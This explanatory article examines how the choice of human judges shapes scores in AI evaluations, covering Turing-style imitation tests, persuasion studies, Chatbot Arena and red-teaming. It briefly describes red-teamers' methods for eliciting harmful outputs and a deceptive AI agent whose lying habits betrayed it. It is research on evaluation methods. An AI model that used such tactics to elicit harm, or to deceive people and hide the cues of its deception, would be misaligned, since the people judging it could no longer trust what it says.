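# How the choice of human judges shapes results of human-comparison AI evaluations

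## How human verdicts become a score for an AI system

In a human-comparison evaluation, an AI system's score comes from people's verdicts or reactions. Researchers use these evaluations for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a chatbot can pass for a person, whether it changes minds better than a human does, which of two answers people prefer, or whether a reply is harmful. A *judge* is anyone whose verdict or reaction goes into the score. The *judge population* is the group from which researchers draw their judges, such as undergraduates or visitors to a website.

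The choice of judge population can greatly affect the score. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, asked people to chat by text with a human and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the human. One of the systems was LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, with written instructions to play a particular character (a "persona prompt"). Paid online workers chose the model as the human in 65% of games, more often than they chose the real human, while undergraduates chose it in 45%, slightly less often than the real human. The university's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, gives the combined figure of 56% and describes the model as statistically indistinguishable from its human competitors. A score's *population-dependence* is how much it changes when the judge population changes and the AI system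 does not.

### The four formats

The San Diego experiment is an *imitation test*, a format that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a party game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from a third player in another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, and she tries to help the questioner. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. Modern versions call the judge the *interrogator*, as Turing did, and the two hidden parties *witnesses*. At San Diego the interrogator had both chats on a split screen, questioned both witnesses for five minutes (fifteen in a replication) and then judged which one was human.

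An AI system's score is its *win rate*, the share of verdicts that go to it. An interrogator who tossed a coin would give it 50%, so researchers compare the win rate with that chance level. The win rate also compares the system with the human witnesses, because every verdict for one witness is a verdict against the other. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games at San Diego, the humans opposite it won 27%. Judges who pick the machine that often have noticed a difference between the witnesses but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Some researchers therefore want to measure *sensitivity*, which is how well a judge distinguishes two sources, apart from any bias towards one answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports sensitivity for its interrogators.

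The 50% mark also depends on the judge having to choose. In the Finnish imitation test reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), interrogators could answer "undecided". Over 36 games, their final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model fooled them in only 44% of games, but they did no better than guessing, since they were right about as often as they were wrong.

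A *persuasion test* records the judge's reaction rather than a verdict. The judge is the *persuadee*, the person someone is trying to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 persuadees. In three of them, the persuadee rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a *persuader* for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either an AI system or a human, and the persuadee was not told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

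The score is the difference in final agreement between the persuaded group and the control group, in percentage points, adjusted for people's initial agreement. A score of zero means that the persuader moved people no further than small talk did, and there is no meaningful chance level. To compare AI with humans, the researchers subtract the human persuaders' score from the AI systems' score. Ordinary online workers moved agreement 4.7 points more than the control condition did, and the AI systems moved it 8.2 points more than the workers did. The fourth experiment replaced the rating scale with the amount of a £1 bonus that persuadees chose to give to the charity Save the Children.

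In a *preference arena*, people compare answers from two unnamed AI models, and their votes rank the models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a public website that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presented as an open platform where anyone could try language models for free. The visitor types any question and sees two answers side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then clicks one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The votes yield a win rate for each pair of models, where 50% again means no preference, and a statistical formula combines all the pairs into ratings. By April 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The win rates and ratings compare models only with each other,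 so a model could top the ranking and still write worse answers than a competent person.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, then rating how bad the result was. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic, in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and by these self-ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded. The researchers did not define "harmful" and relied on the workers' own sense of it.

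Most red-teaming studies now report an *attack success rate*, which Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) define in *What Counts as Attack Success?* as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. The evaluator is often software, and only 13 of the 76 papers they reviewed used human annotators. People still decide what the software counts as harm, and their decision affects the score. Two automated evaluators gave success rates of 1.9% and 7.7% for the same 520 replies from one model. There is no chance level or human competitor to compare a rate with, so 5% is high or low only relative to the rate for another model, safeguard or method of attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons involve rates that measure different things, and so cannot support the conclusions researchers draw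 about which system is safer.

### Judges, baselines and the people who ask the questions

People have three roles in these tests. Some act as judges. Some form the *human baseline*, the group whose performance is compared with the AI's. Others supply the questions or attacks that the AI system has to respond to. One person can have two of these roles at once, which is partly why discussions of the results so often confuse the roles.

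| Format | Judge | Human baseline | Supplier of questions or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation test | Interrogator | Human witnesses | Interrogator |
| Persuasion test | Persuadee | Human persuaders | Researchers or persuaders, who pick the issues |
| Preference arena | Voter | None | Voter |
| Red-teaming | Attacker, separate reviewer or software | None | Attacker |

A change in any of the three can move the score while the AI system stays as it was. For the judges, Chatbot Arena offers a cleaner case than the San Diego experiment. Chiang and colleagues took 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker Llama-2-13b on which visitors had already voted, and gave the same questions and answers to graduate students with instructions to check the facts. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 81% among the visitors, and 89% and 87% in the verdicts of two student experts. Nothing in the answers had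 changed. (The students did have more careful instructions as well as more training, so the rise is not due to expertise alone.)

In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems' lead over humans depended on which humans they were compared with. The AI systems led randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The people being persuaded came from the same online pool in both comparisons, and the lead shrank by almost half because the human persuaders were better. The claim that AI "out-persuades humans" fits both results, so readers have good reason to ask which humans were used for comparison.

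To isolate the effect of the questions voters ask, Chiang and colleagues replaced the voters with another AI model as the only judge. They drew 30 questions from each of several topics on the site and compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, both models from 2023. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. Even with only 30 questions per topic, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. An arena full of programmers would therefore show a different gap between the two models than one full of film lovers, even if both groups judged in exactly the same way.

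Changing the judges tends to change other roles in the evaluation too. At UC San Diego, students questioned other students, so switching participant groups changed both the interrogators and the human witnesses. The UC San Diego study suggests that the students may have done better because they shared "common ground" with the human witness, such as details of campus life they could ask about. Some of the 20-point difference for LLaMa may therefore come from the pairing of judge and witness rather than the judges' general skill. In an arena, new voters also bring new questions. At Anthropic, crowdworkers rated their own attacks. Ganguli and colleagues regarded these self-ratings as subjective, so they later had other people rate a sample of the conversations.

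### Expertise, incentives and susceptibility

Judge populations differ in many ways, of which three matter most for the scores.

*Expertise* is the knowledge a judge has that bears on the verdict. A *specialist* is a judge trained in the field of the work, and a *lay judge* is one without that training. The same person can be a specialist in one field and a lay judge in another. While labelling replies for harm, Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who programs can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Readers therefore learn little from a panel being called "expert" unless they also know the field.

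*Incentives* are what a judge stands to gain or lose by judging carefully, quickly or in a particular direction. Someone filling in a restaurant's feedback card for a free coffee has less reason to think carefully than someone choosing the restaurant for a wedding. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their persuadees about £12 an hour. Arena voters are unpaid but get free use of the models, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers. On Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, Ganguli and colleagues paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so workers who finished sooner earned more per hour. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing only the group and the first letter. The incentive affected how these workers attacked the model, but they also graded the attacks.

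*Susceptibility* is how easily a given message or manner moves a judge's verdict or attitude. Persuasion tests measure this, and it varies among the people being persuaded. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose starting agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues caution, however, that people who already agree have less room to move. In imitation tests, the familiar form of susceptibility is the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to imagine intelligence in a computer's behaviour. It is named after a simple scripted chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966.

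Expertise can make judges harder to fool, but it can also bias them. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, points to a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. Someone who has worked out the rules behind a machine's behaviour will see no intelligence in it, while another person watching the same machine will. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing expected experts to explain away the machine's performance and preferred ordinary people as interrogators partly for that reason.

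### Turing's forecast and its "average interrogator"

In the most quoted sentence of his 1950 paper, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years programmers could get a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the two parties correctly after five minutes of questioning. If the interrogator has to choose, the machine would win at least 30% of the time.

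*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's 30% figure was a forecast, not a pass mark. His own criterion was whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with the machine as in the game between a man and a woman. A result can match the forecast without meeting that criterion. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games at San Diego and LLaMa-3.1-405B won 38%. Both results exceed 30%, about 25 years later than Turing forecast, but fall short of the 50% at which a machine does as well as the human witnesses.

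Turing's forecast already describes the judges, though only loosely. He was a little more explicit in a 1952 BBC discussion, where he said that the jury "should not be expert about machines". In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "average interrogator". The usual meaning is a person without special training, which would exclude computer scientists and psychologists. Kabbach prefers a statistical meaning, in which the average interrogator is the mean of many people's judgments rather than an individual. The two meanings are compatible, and Turing did envisage multiple interrogators and a count of their correct answers.

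The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected in 1995 that Turing's conditions leave the judge unspecified, although success depends on how clever, knowledgeable and insightful the judge is. Kabbach uses the statistical reading to reply that individual differences average out when a whole jury decides. Averaging limits the influence of a single gullible or unusually sharp interrogator. It does much less to limit the effect of which jury is chosen, since the 65% and the 45% for LLaMa were both averages over many interrogators. Kabbach accepts that Turing left the make-up of the jury open, and warns that a jury from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies will pick out what seems normal in those societies.

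## Two reasons judges fail to tell AI from human

When judges in an imitation test do no better than guessing, the result has two possible explanations. The AI system's text may contain nothing that distinguishes it from human text, so no judge could succeed. Or the text may contain clues that these particular judges missed. In *Beyond pass or fail*, a team led from the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. *Encoding* is the information a text contains about its source, and *readout* is a judge's extraction of that information.

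The difference matters when generalising from one group of judges to another. If encoding has failed, the result does not depend on who judges, because students, detectives and computer scientists will all be right half the time. If only readout has failed, the score reflects those judges as much as the AI system, and a different group might do much better. A chance-level score is consistent with both explanations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

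### The best that any judge could do

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) defines a failure of encoding mathematically. It treats human and AI writers as each drawing texts from a probability distribution over possible texts. A perfect judge knows both distributions and names the source more likely to have produced a given text. Even this judge is wrong whenever the less likely source wrote it. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. TV runs from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when no text could come from both.

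Suppose a question has three possible answers. People give them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the AI system gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Adding up the smaller figure for each answer gives an overlap of 70%, so TV is 0.3 and the perfect judge is wrong 35% of the time. Training or paying the judges cannot bring the error below that. If TV is 0, the perfect judge does no better than chance.

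Nobody can write down these probabilities for real prose. Schnell also argues that human writing has no single set of probabilities, since a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different texts. The amount of encoding therefore depends on who wrote the human texts as well as on the AI system. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary. The original essays looked machine-written because their wording was predictable, as second-language writing often is.

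In practice, researchers look for any judge, human or software, that can tell AI output from human output. One clear success shows that the outputs contain information that distinguishes them. A failure is much weaker evidence that they don't, because a better judge might still succeed.

### 3,824 people, one choice each

The Hamburg team took its texts from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how people reason about other minds. Each story is a short scene involving, say, a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by an open question about what a character thinks or is doing. The team paired 119 human answers with 119 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. It later made 120 new pairs, using new answers from humans and from GPT-5, released in August 2025. Every answer had earned full marks under the test's scoring rules, so judges could not identify the AI by looking for faulty reasoning.

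The human judges were 3,824 native English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each read one story and two answers, knowing that a person had written one and an AI system the other. Half were asked to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. Four people judged each pair in each order under each instruction, which makes 1,904 choices for the GPT-4 pairs and 1,920 for the GPT-5 pairs. Each model also judged its own pairs on the same schedule.

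### Separating sensitivity from bias

A judge who always answers "the first one" will be right half the time, whatever the texts contain. Accuracy therefore mixes sensitivity (how well the judge can tell the texts apart) with bias (a tendency to favor one answer), as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains in its entry on signal detection theory. The theory measures the two separately.

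Call the answer that the judge has to find the target. The hit rate, H, is how often the judge says "first" when the target is first. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often the judge says "first" when the target is second. Sensitivity (d') and bias (c) are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge who says "first" 75% of the time when that is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong has a d' of 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35. The two z-values cancel in the second formula, so c is 0 and the judge has no bias. A negative c means the judge favours "first".

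An unbiased judge's proportion correct is Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d' of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 69% and 2 gives 84%. Percent correct understates a biased judge's sensitivity. A judge who says "first" 98% of the time when the target is first and 38% of the time when it is second is right in 80% of cases and has a d' of 2.36. An unbiased judge with the same percent correct has a d' of 1.68.

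Comparing d' between studies takes care because researchers use more than one formula for two-choice tasks. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) uses a formula in which a d' of 1 means about 76% correct rather than 69%.

The conversion is also rough for the Hamburg data. The team calculated d' for each pair of answers from only four choices in each order, and applied a standard correction that pulls extreme proportions towards the middle. With that correction, eight right choices out of eight give a d' of 2.56, which converts to 90%. The percentages below are therefore probably somewhat low, especially for the best judges.

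### People got worse while GPT-5 improved

| Judge | Source of the AI answers | d' when asked to find the AI | d' when asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (about 75% correct) | 1.10 (71%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (29%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

*Percentages are Φ(d'/2), the accuracy of an unbiased judge with that sensitivity.*

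People were fairly good at telling human answers from GPT-4's and much worse at telling them from GPT-5's. When they had to pick the human answer in a GPT-5 pair, the 95% confidence interval for d' ran from 0.07 to 0.48, or about 51% to 59% correct. A smaller study could easily have reported that result as chance.

The wording of the task also affected accuracy. With GPT-5 pairs, people were about ten percentage points better when asked to pick out the AI's answer than when asked to pick out the human's, although the two are logically the same choice. A claim that people "can't tell" an AI system from a human may therefore depend partly on which one the researchers asked them to find.

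GPT-4's results show why it is useful to separate sensitivity from bias. When asked to identify the AI's answer, it strongly favored whichever answer came first (c = −0.715). When asked to identify the human's answer, its sensitivity was well below zero, meaning it usually chose the AI's answer. It treated longer answers as human. Like the San Diego interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human, it had detected a real difference but misinterpreted it.

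GPT-5's success as a judge rules out a complete failure of encoding, because the pairs that people judged with 55% to 65% accuracy contained enough information for GPT-5 to reach about 85%. Judging its own model's answers may have helped GPT-5, though GPT-4 also judged its own and did badly. AI judges are not always better than people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that, in a test with spoken dialogue, nine AI judges averaged 45% accuracy and people averaged 73%.

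### A simple classifier could still separate the texts

The Hamburg team also measured encoding without relying on a person or a chatbot. It scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and emotional language, then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to use the differences between two answers to predict which one a human had written. The classifier's accuracy was 0.983 for GPT-4 pairs and 0.925 for GPT-5 pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

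Encoding was weaker for GPT-5 than for GPT-4, since GPT-5's answers were harder to separate from human ones. But 92.5% is still very high, and people scored far lower, so most of their errors against GPT-5 look like failures of readout.

The classifier had an advantage over the human judges because it learned from labelled pairs, whereas each person saw a single pair and had no chance to practise. Its high score shows that the texts contained usable information, but not that an untrained reader should have found it. However, the classifier used ordinary features that the team chose from the cues judges mentioned when explaining their decisions.

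Other researchers have found the same gap between people and software. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models write replies to social media posts. A trained classifier identified the replies with 70% to 80% accuracy, even after the researchers had optimised them to seem human. They suggest that such text may pass tests with human judges because of the limits of human perception. The gap also appears in live chats. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.6% accuracy for the human interrogators and 89.4% for the commercial detector GPTZero on 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego imitation test.

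A classifier can also miss information that people use, so its accuracy is only a lower bound on how much information the text encodes. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, after warning about half of them that AI-detection software would check their work. Other people then read one piece from each group and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured. The readers may have noticed something that the measurements missed. But the evidence is thin because the 1,999 choices concerned only 41 texts, and a few unusual ones could have produced the whole effect.

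### Many people relied on an outdated cue

To find out why judges did badly at telling GPT-5's answers from human ones, the Hamburg team trained a second set of classifiers to predict which answer a judge would choose as human. The first set had predicted which answer was actually human, so comparing the two shows whether judges relied on the features that distinguished the sources. The team measured the match with an alignment score. A score of 1 means that judges weighted the features just as the first classifiers did, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that they weighted every feature in the opposite direction.

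Length was the most informative feature of GPT-4's answers, which were longer than the human ones. People used this cue correctly, with alignment scores of 0.78 when looking for the AI and 0.70 when looking for the human. GPT-5's answers stood out mainly for denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, and no longer for length. Many people still gave length considerable weight and made little use of the better cues, and their alignment fell to 0.62 and 0.35. As a judge, GPT-5 scored 0.92 on both tasks.

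The likely explanation is that people had learned what older chatbots sounded like and had not caught up with newer ones. Results from frequent chatbot users partly support this. When asked to find the AI's answer in GPT-5 pairs, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week had higher sensitivity than the rest. They gave weight to punctuation and typing errors and, unlike the others, did not rely on length. But frequent users did no better when asked to find the human answer, so they had only partly caught up. They may also differ from others in age or education, so their advantage may not come from practice.

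A cue can also be useful for one model and useless for another of about the same age. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) reports that length alone separated GPT-5.5's texts from human writing with a score of 0.880, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.517 for texts from Anthropic's Claude Opus. A judge who had learned to spot GPT-5.5 by length would gain almost nothing from that cue when judging Claude Opus. Experience with AI systems is therefore a fairly vague qualification for a judge unless researchers say which systems.

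Asking judges how they decided is only a partial check on readout. The Hamburg team compared the judges' written explanations with the features that predicted their choices. People's explanations matched their choices moderately well in the GPT-4 comparison, with alignment scores a little above 0.6. GPT-5 was the more accurate judge, but its explanations scored only about 0.3. For example, it reported that greater detail suggested an AI writer, but it treated detail as a sign of a human when choosing.

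These findings come from a narrow setting. The judges read finished answers to eight stories and could not ask follow-up questions. In a live test, the interrogator's questions affect what the witnesses write, so a skilled interrogator can draw out more differences between AI and human answers as well as notice them better. Both AI systems came from OpenAI, and neither had instructions to imitate a person. A model told to do so might add typing errors and drop some punctuation, which would remove the cues that worked best against GPT-5. The human answers in the two comparisons also came from different groups, so differences between the human writers may explain part of the change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

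### Feedback improved people's judgments

If people fail because they rely on the wrong cues, telling them when they are wrong should help. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 254 native Czech speakers. Each person saw 17 pairs of short passages, drawn at random from the same pool of 672. In each pair, one passage was the real continuation of a Czech text and the other was a continuation by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A random half of the participants learned the right answer after every pair, and the rest learned the answers only at the end.

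People without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and people with feedback 65.1%. The second figure includes the early pairs, which participants judged before they had much chance to learn. Since both groups judged passages from the same pool, the 9.7-point difference must come from readout. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of chatbot users because feedback was assigned at random.

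Feedback corrected some mistaken beliefs. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when that assumption was true. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high, which suggests that participants relied on the assumption less. Those without feedback were also wrong more often than right when they gave the highest confidence rating.

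A single session of feedback turned near-chance judges into moderately good ones. Most participants had university degrees, so the ten-point gain may not carry over to other groups. Still, an imitation test that gave a result of 55% with untrained judges would probably have given a different result if they had practised first.

### The cues that RogueAI players missed

Judges can miss information about honesty as well as about authorship. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin et al., 2026) describes a detective game that visitors played at an Italian science festival over three days. Each player could ask two AI agents up to four questions each about a fictional crime, then decided which one to shut down. One agent was instructed always to tell the truth, while the other was guilty and allowed to lie. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the task was to find the deceiver rather than to tell an AI system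 from a human.

Players identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%, slightly better than chance. Yet the deceptive agent talked differently from the truthful one. It asked the player 0.36 questions per answer, three times as many as the truthful agent. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" or "probably" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent, and its answers were slightly shorter. A logistic regression using these habits and the use of ellipses identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games. Even the rule "choose the agent that used fewer words" was right in 60.8% of games, although Candussio and colleagues devised it after seeing the data, and it beat the players by only 4.2 percentage points.

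The players' questions suggest that they were looking elsewhere. In 43% of games, the player asked about specific facts such as times and access logs, and accuracy in those games was 52.8%, against 59.5% in the others. In 37%, the player accused an agent directly, and accuracy was 50.6%, against 60.2% without an accusation. The players seem to have concentrated on what the agents claimed, when the more useful evidence was in how they answered. (The accusations may not have caused the lower accuracy, since players who were already lost may have been more likely to make them.)

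Candussio and colleagues conclude that players did not use the signature. Unlike the Hamburg team, they did not model players' choices, so they cannot say how much weight players gave each habit. Some players may have noticed the hedging but believed a good alibi anyway.

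## The same chatbot before different interrogators

If a chatbot's score depends on how well judges read the clues, the same chatbot should do better with some groups of judges than with others. The San Diego experiment tests this fairly directly, because the researchers ran almost the same imitation test with two judge populations and published the results separately. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes both versions. It circulated as a preprint in 2025, and *PNAS* published it in May 2026 with an additional experiment.

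### How the test worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, who took part for course credit. After analysing the results, they repeated the experiment with 158 paid workers from Prolific. The students were 20.9 years old on average, and the workers were 39.1.

Each participant played eight rounds with people from the same group, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Participants did not find out between rounds whether verdicts were right. Interrogators could end a game before the five-minute limit, and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

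The experiment had six AI witnesses. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each came in two versions. One had a short prompt that told it to convince the interrogator it was human and gave it some background facts. The other also had the persona prompt, which told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The other two witnesses were GPT-4o with the short prompt and ELIZA, the scripted chatbot from the 1960s. Over four rounds, each interrogator met both versions with the persona, one of the two versions without it, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

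### ELIZA as a check on the judges

ELIZA was included as a check on the interrogators. If they had been bored and clicking at random, it would have won about half its games. It won 18% among students and 27% among workers, both significantly below 50%.

These figures also give a rough upper limit on how much guessing there was. If some interrogators guessed and everyone else spotted ELIZA, ELIZA would win half of the guessers' games and no others, so the share of guessers would be twice its win rate. On that assumption, at most 37% of the students' verdicts on ELIZA and 55% of the workers' were guesses. The true shares are probably lower, because some people judged ELIZA to be human for a reason. One interrogator wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another had noticed sarcasm.

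ELIZA dates from the 1960s, so identifying it does not demand much of a judge. But the interrogators could also identify at least one recent model when it had no persona to play. GPT-4o won 21% of its games overall, compared with ELIZA's 23%.

### Which results changed with the judges

| AI witness | Win rate among students | Win rate among paid workers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 6 |
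| LLaMa with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 19 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 14 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 21 |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 9 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 9 |

The paid workers mistook each of the six AI witnesses for the human more often than the students did. Over all games, the students identified the human 61% of the time and the workers 47%.

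Both groups of interrogators produced nearly the same ranking of how well the AI witnesses passed for human. GPT-4.5 with a persona came first, LLaMa with a persona second, and ELIZA and GPT-4o last. Only GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without a persona swapped places, and they were so close in both groups that the swap could easily be chance.

The answer to whether a system "passes" was less stable. Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. They also tested a stronger claim, that the system beat the human witnesses by winning significantly more than 50%. GPT-4.5 with a persona met the stronger standard in both groups, and ELIZA failed in both. For the three systems in between, the result depended on the group:

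| AI witness | Students | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa with persona | Passes | Beats the human witnesses |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | Fails | Passes |
| LLaMa without persona | Fails | Passes |

Some of those passes are weak because a system can pass when it has played too few games to show that its win rate is below 50%. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42.1% of 76 games against the workers. The same win rate over about 110 games would have been significantly below 50%, and the model would have failed.

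LLaMa's 19-point difference is too large to put down to luck. The usual test divides the difference between two proportions by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance:

z = (0.6475 − 0.4537) / √(0.6475 × 0.3525/139 + 0.4537 × 0.5463/108) = 0.1938 / 0.0627 ≈ 3.1

(This z is a test statistic, not the conversion function used to calculate d'.) If the two populations were the same, a difference this large in either direction would occur in about 1 in 500 experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 32 points, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence.

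The calculation treats all 247 verdicts as independent. Few of them come from the same interrogator, because each interrogator was due to meet this version of LLaMa only once. But each human witness played up to four games, and an unusually stiff or charming one could have affected several of LLaMa's results. The real uncertainty is therefore probably a little larger than the formula gives. By the same formula, the 6-point difference for GPT-4.5 with a persona has a z of only about 1.1, so chance could easily have produced it.

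The choice of interrogator group affected LLaMa's win rate about as much as the persona prompt. The prompt raised the win rate by 19 points among students and 18 among workers. LLaMa did slightly better without a persona among workers (47.1%) than with one among students (45.4%). A developer who compared those two figures without knowing who the judges were might conclude that the prompt did not help.

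The combined figure of 56% for LLaMa obscures this split between students and workers. It makes LLaMa look about as human as its competitors, which is roughly accurate for the students' games but not for the workers'.

### Why the judges were not the only difference

The students may well be better than the paid workers at spotting chatbots, but the experiment can't establish this because the human witnesses changed along with the interrogators. If the workers were less convincing witnesses than the students, LLaMa would have won more games against them even with the same interrogators.

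The human witnesses' ages may have affected the comparison. The persona prompt described a slangy young person. The human witnesses were usually about 20 in the student group, but averaged nearly 40 in the worker group, where they may have written in a way that interrogators found stiff by comparison. Jones and Bergen also raise the possibility that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

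Students could also draw on their shared knowledge of campus life. They would lose most of that advantage when questioning a paid worker.

The same chatbot also received slightly different instructions in the student and worker games. Jones and Bergen gave the models some of the knowledge that human participants would have, so the prompts included current psychology courses for the student games and the rate of pay for the worker games. This probably made the comparison fairer.

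The paid workers must have differed from the students in what they took to be human, or in how human they themselves seemed as witnesses. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the gap, because guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%. More guessing by the workers would have raised ELIZA's win rate, which did rise. But it would have lowered the rate for GPT-4.5 with a persona from 69% towards 50%, and that rate rose to 76%. It could have raised the rate for LLaMa with a persona from 45% to 50% at most, and that rate reached 65%.

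Jones and Bergen examined whether the questions people asked could explain the gap. The workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo, while the students asked more logic and maths questions. But the students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, including ones that both groups used, so the choice of questions explains little of the gap. The students could have been better judges, or their witnesses could have been easier to recognise.

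To separate the effect of the interrogators from that of the human witnesses, researchers would have to have students question workers and workers question students. They could then see whether LLaMa's win rate depended on which group asked the questions or on which group served as witnesses.

### Age, AI knowledge and chatbot use

After their last round, participants answered questions about themselves. Jones and Bergen found that none of the answers predicted how well people judged in both groups. Age, knowledge of how language models work and frequency of chatbot use made no consistent difference. A few answers predicted performance in one group only. For example, participants who thought they had done well had actually done better only among the students, not the workers.

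These null results are only weak evidence of no effect. Each interrogator gave just four verdicts, which is a very rough measure of ability. Someone who is right 60% of the time on average will get all four right in 13% of cases and no more than one right in 18%. With so much noise, a modest advantage for heavy chatbot users could go unnoticed. The students were also nearly all the same age, so their results could not have shown much about the effect of age.

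The results do rule out a very strong effect, which might have explained the gap between the groups. Knowing the average age and chatbot habits of a new group of judges would do little to help researchers predict how LLaMa would perform with them. The researchers would probably have to run the test again. We also learn little about specialists from the survey, because Jones and Bergen did not recruit any. They suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback.

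### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The models might have passed only because five minutes was too little time for the interrogators to expose them. For the published version, Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific participants, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. The typical game had 44 messages across its two conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

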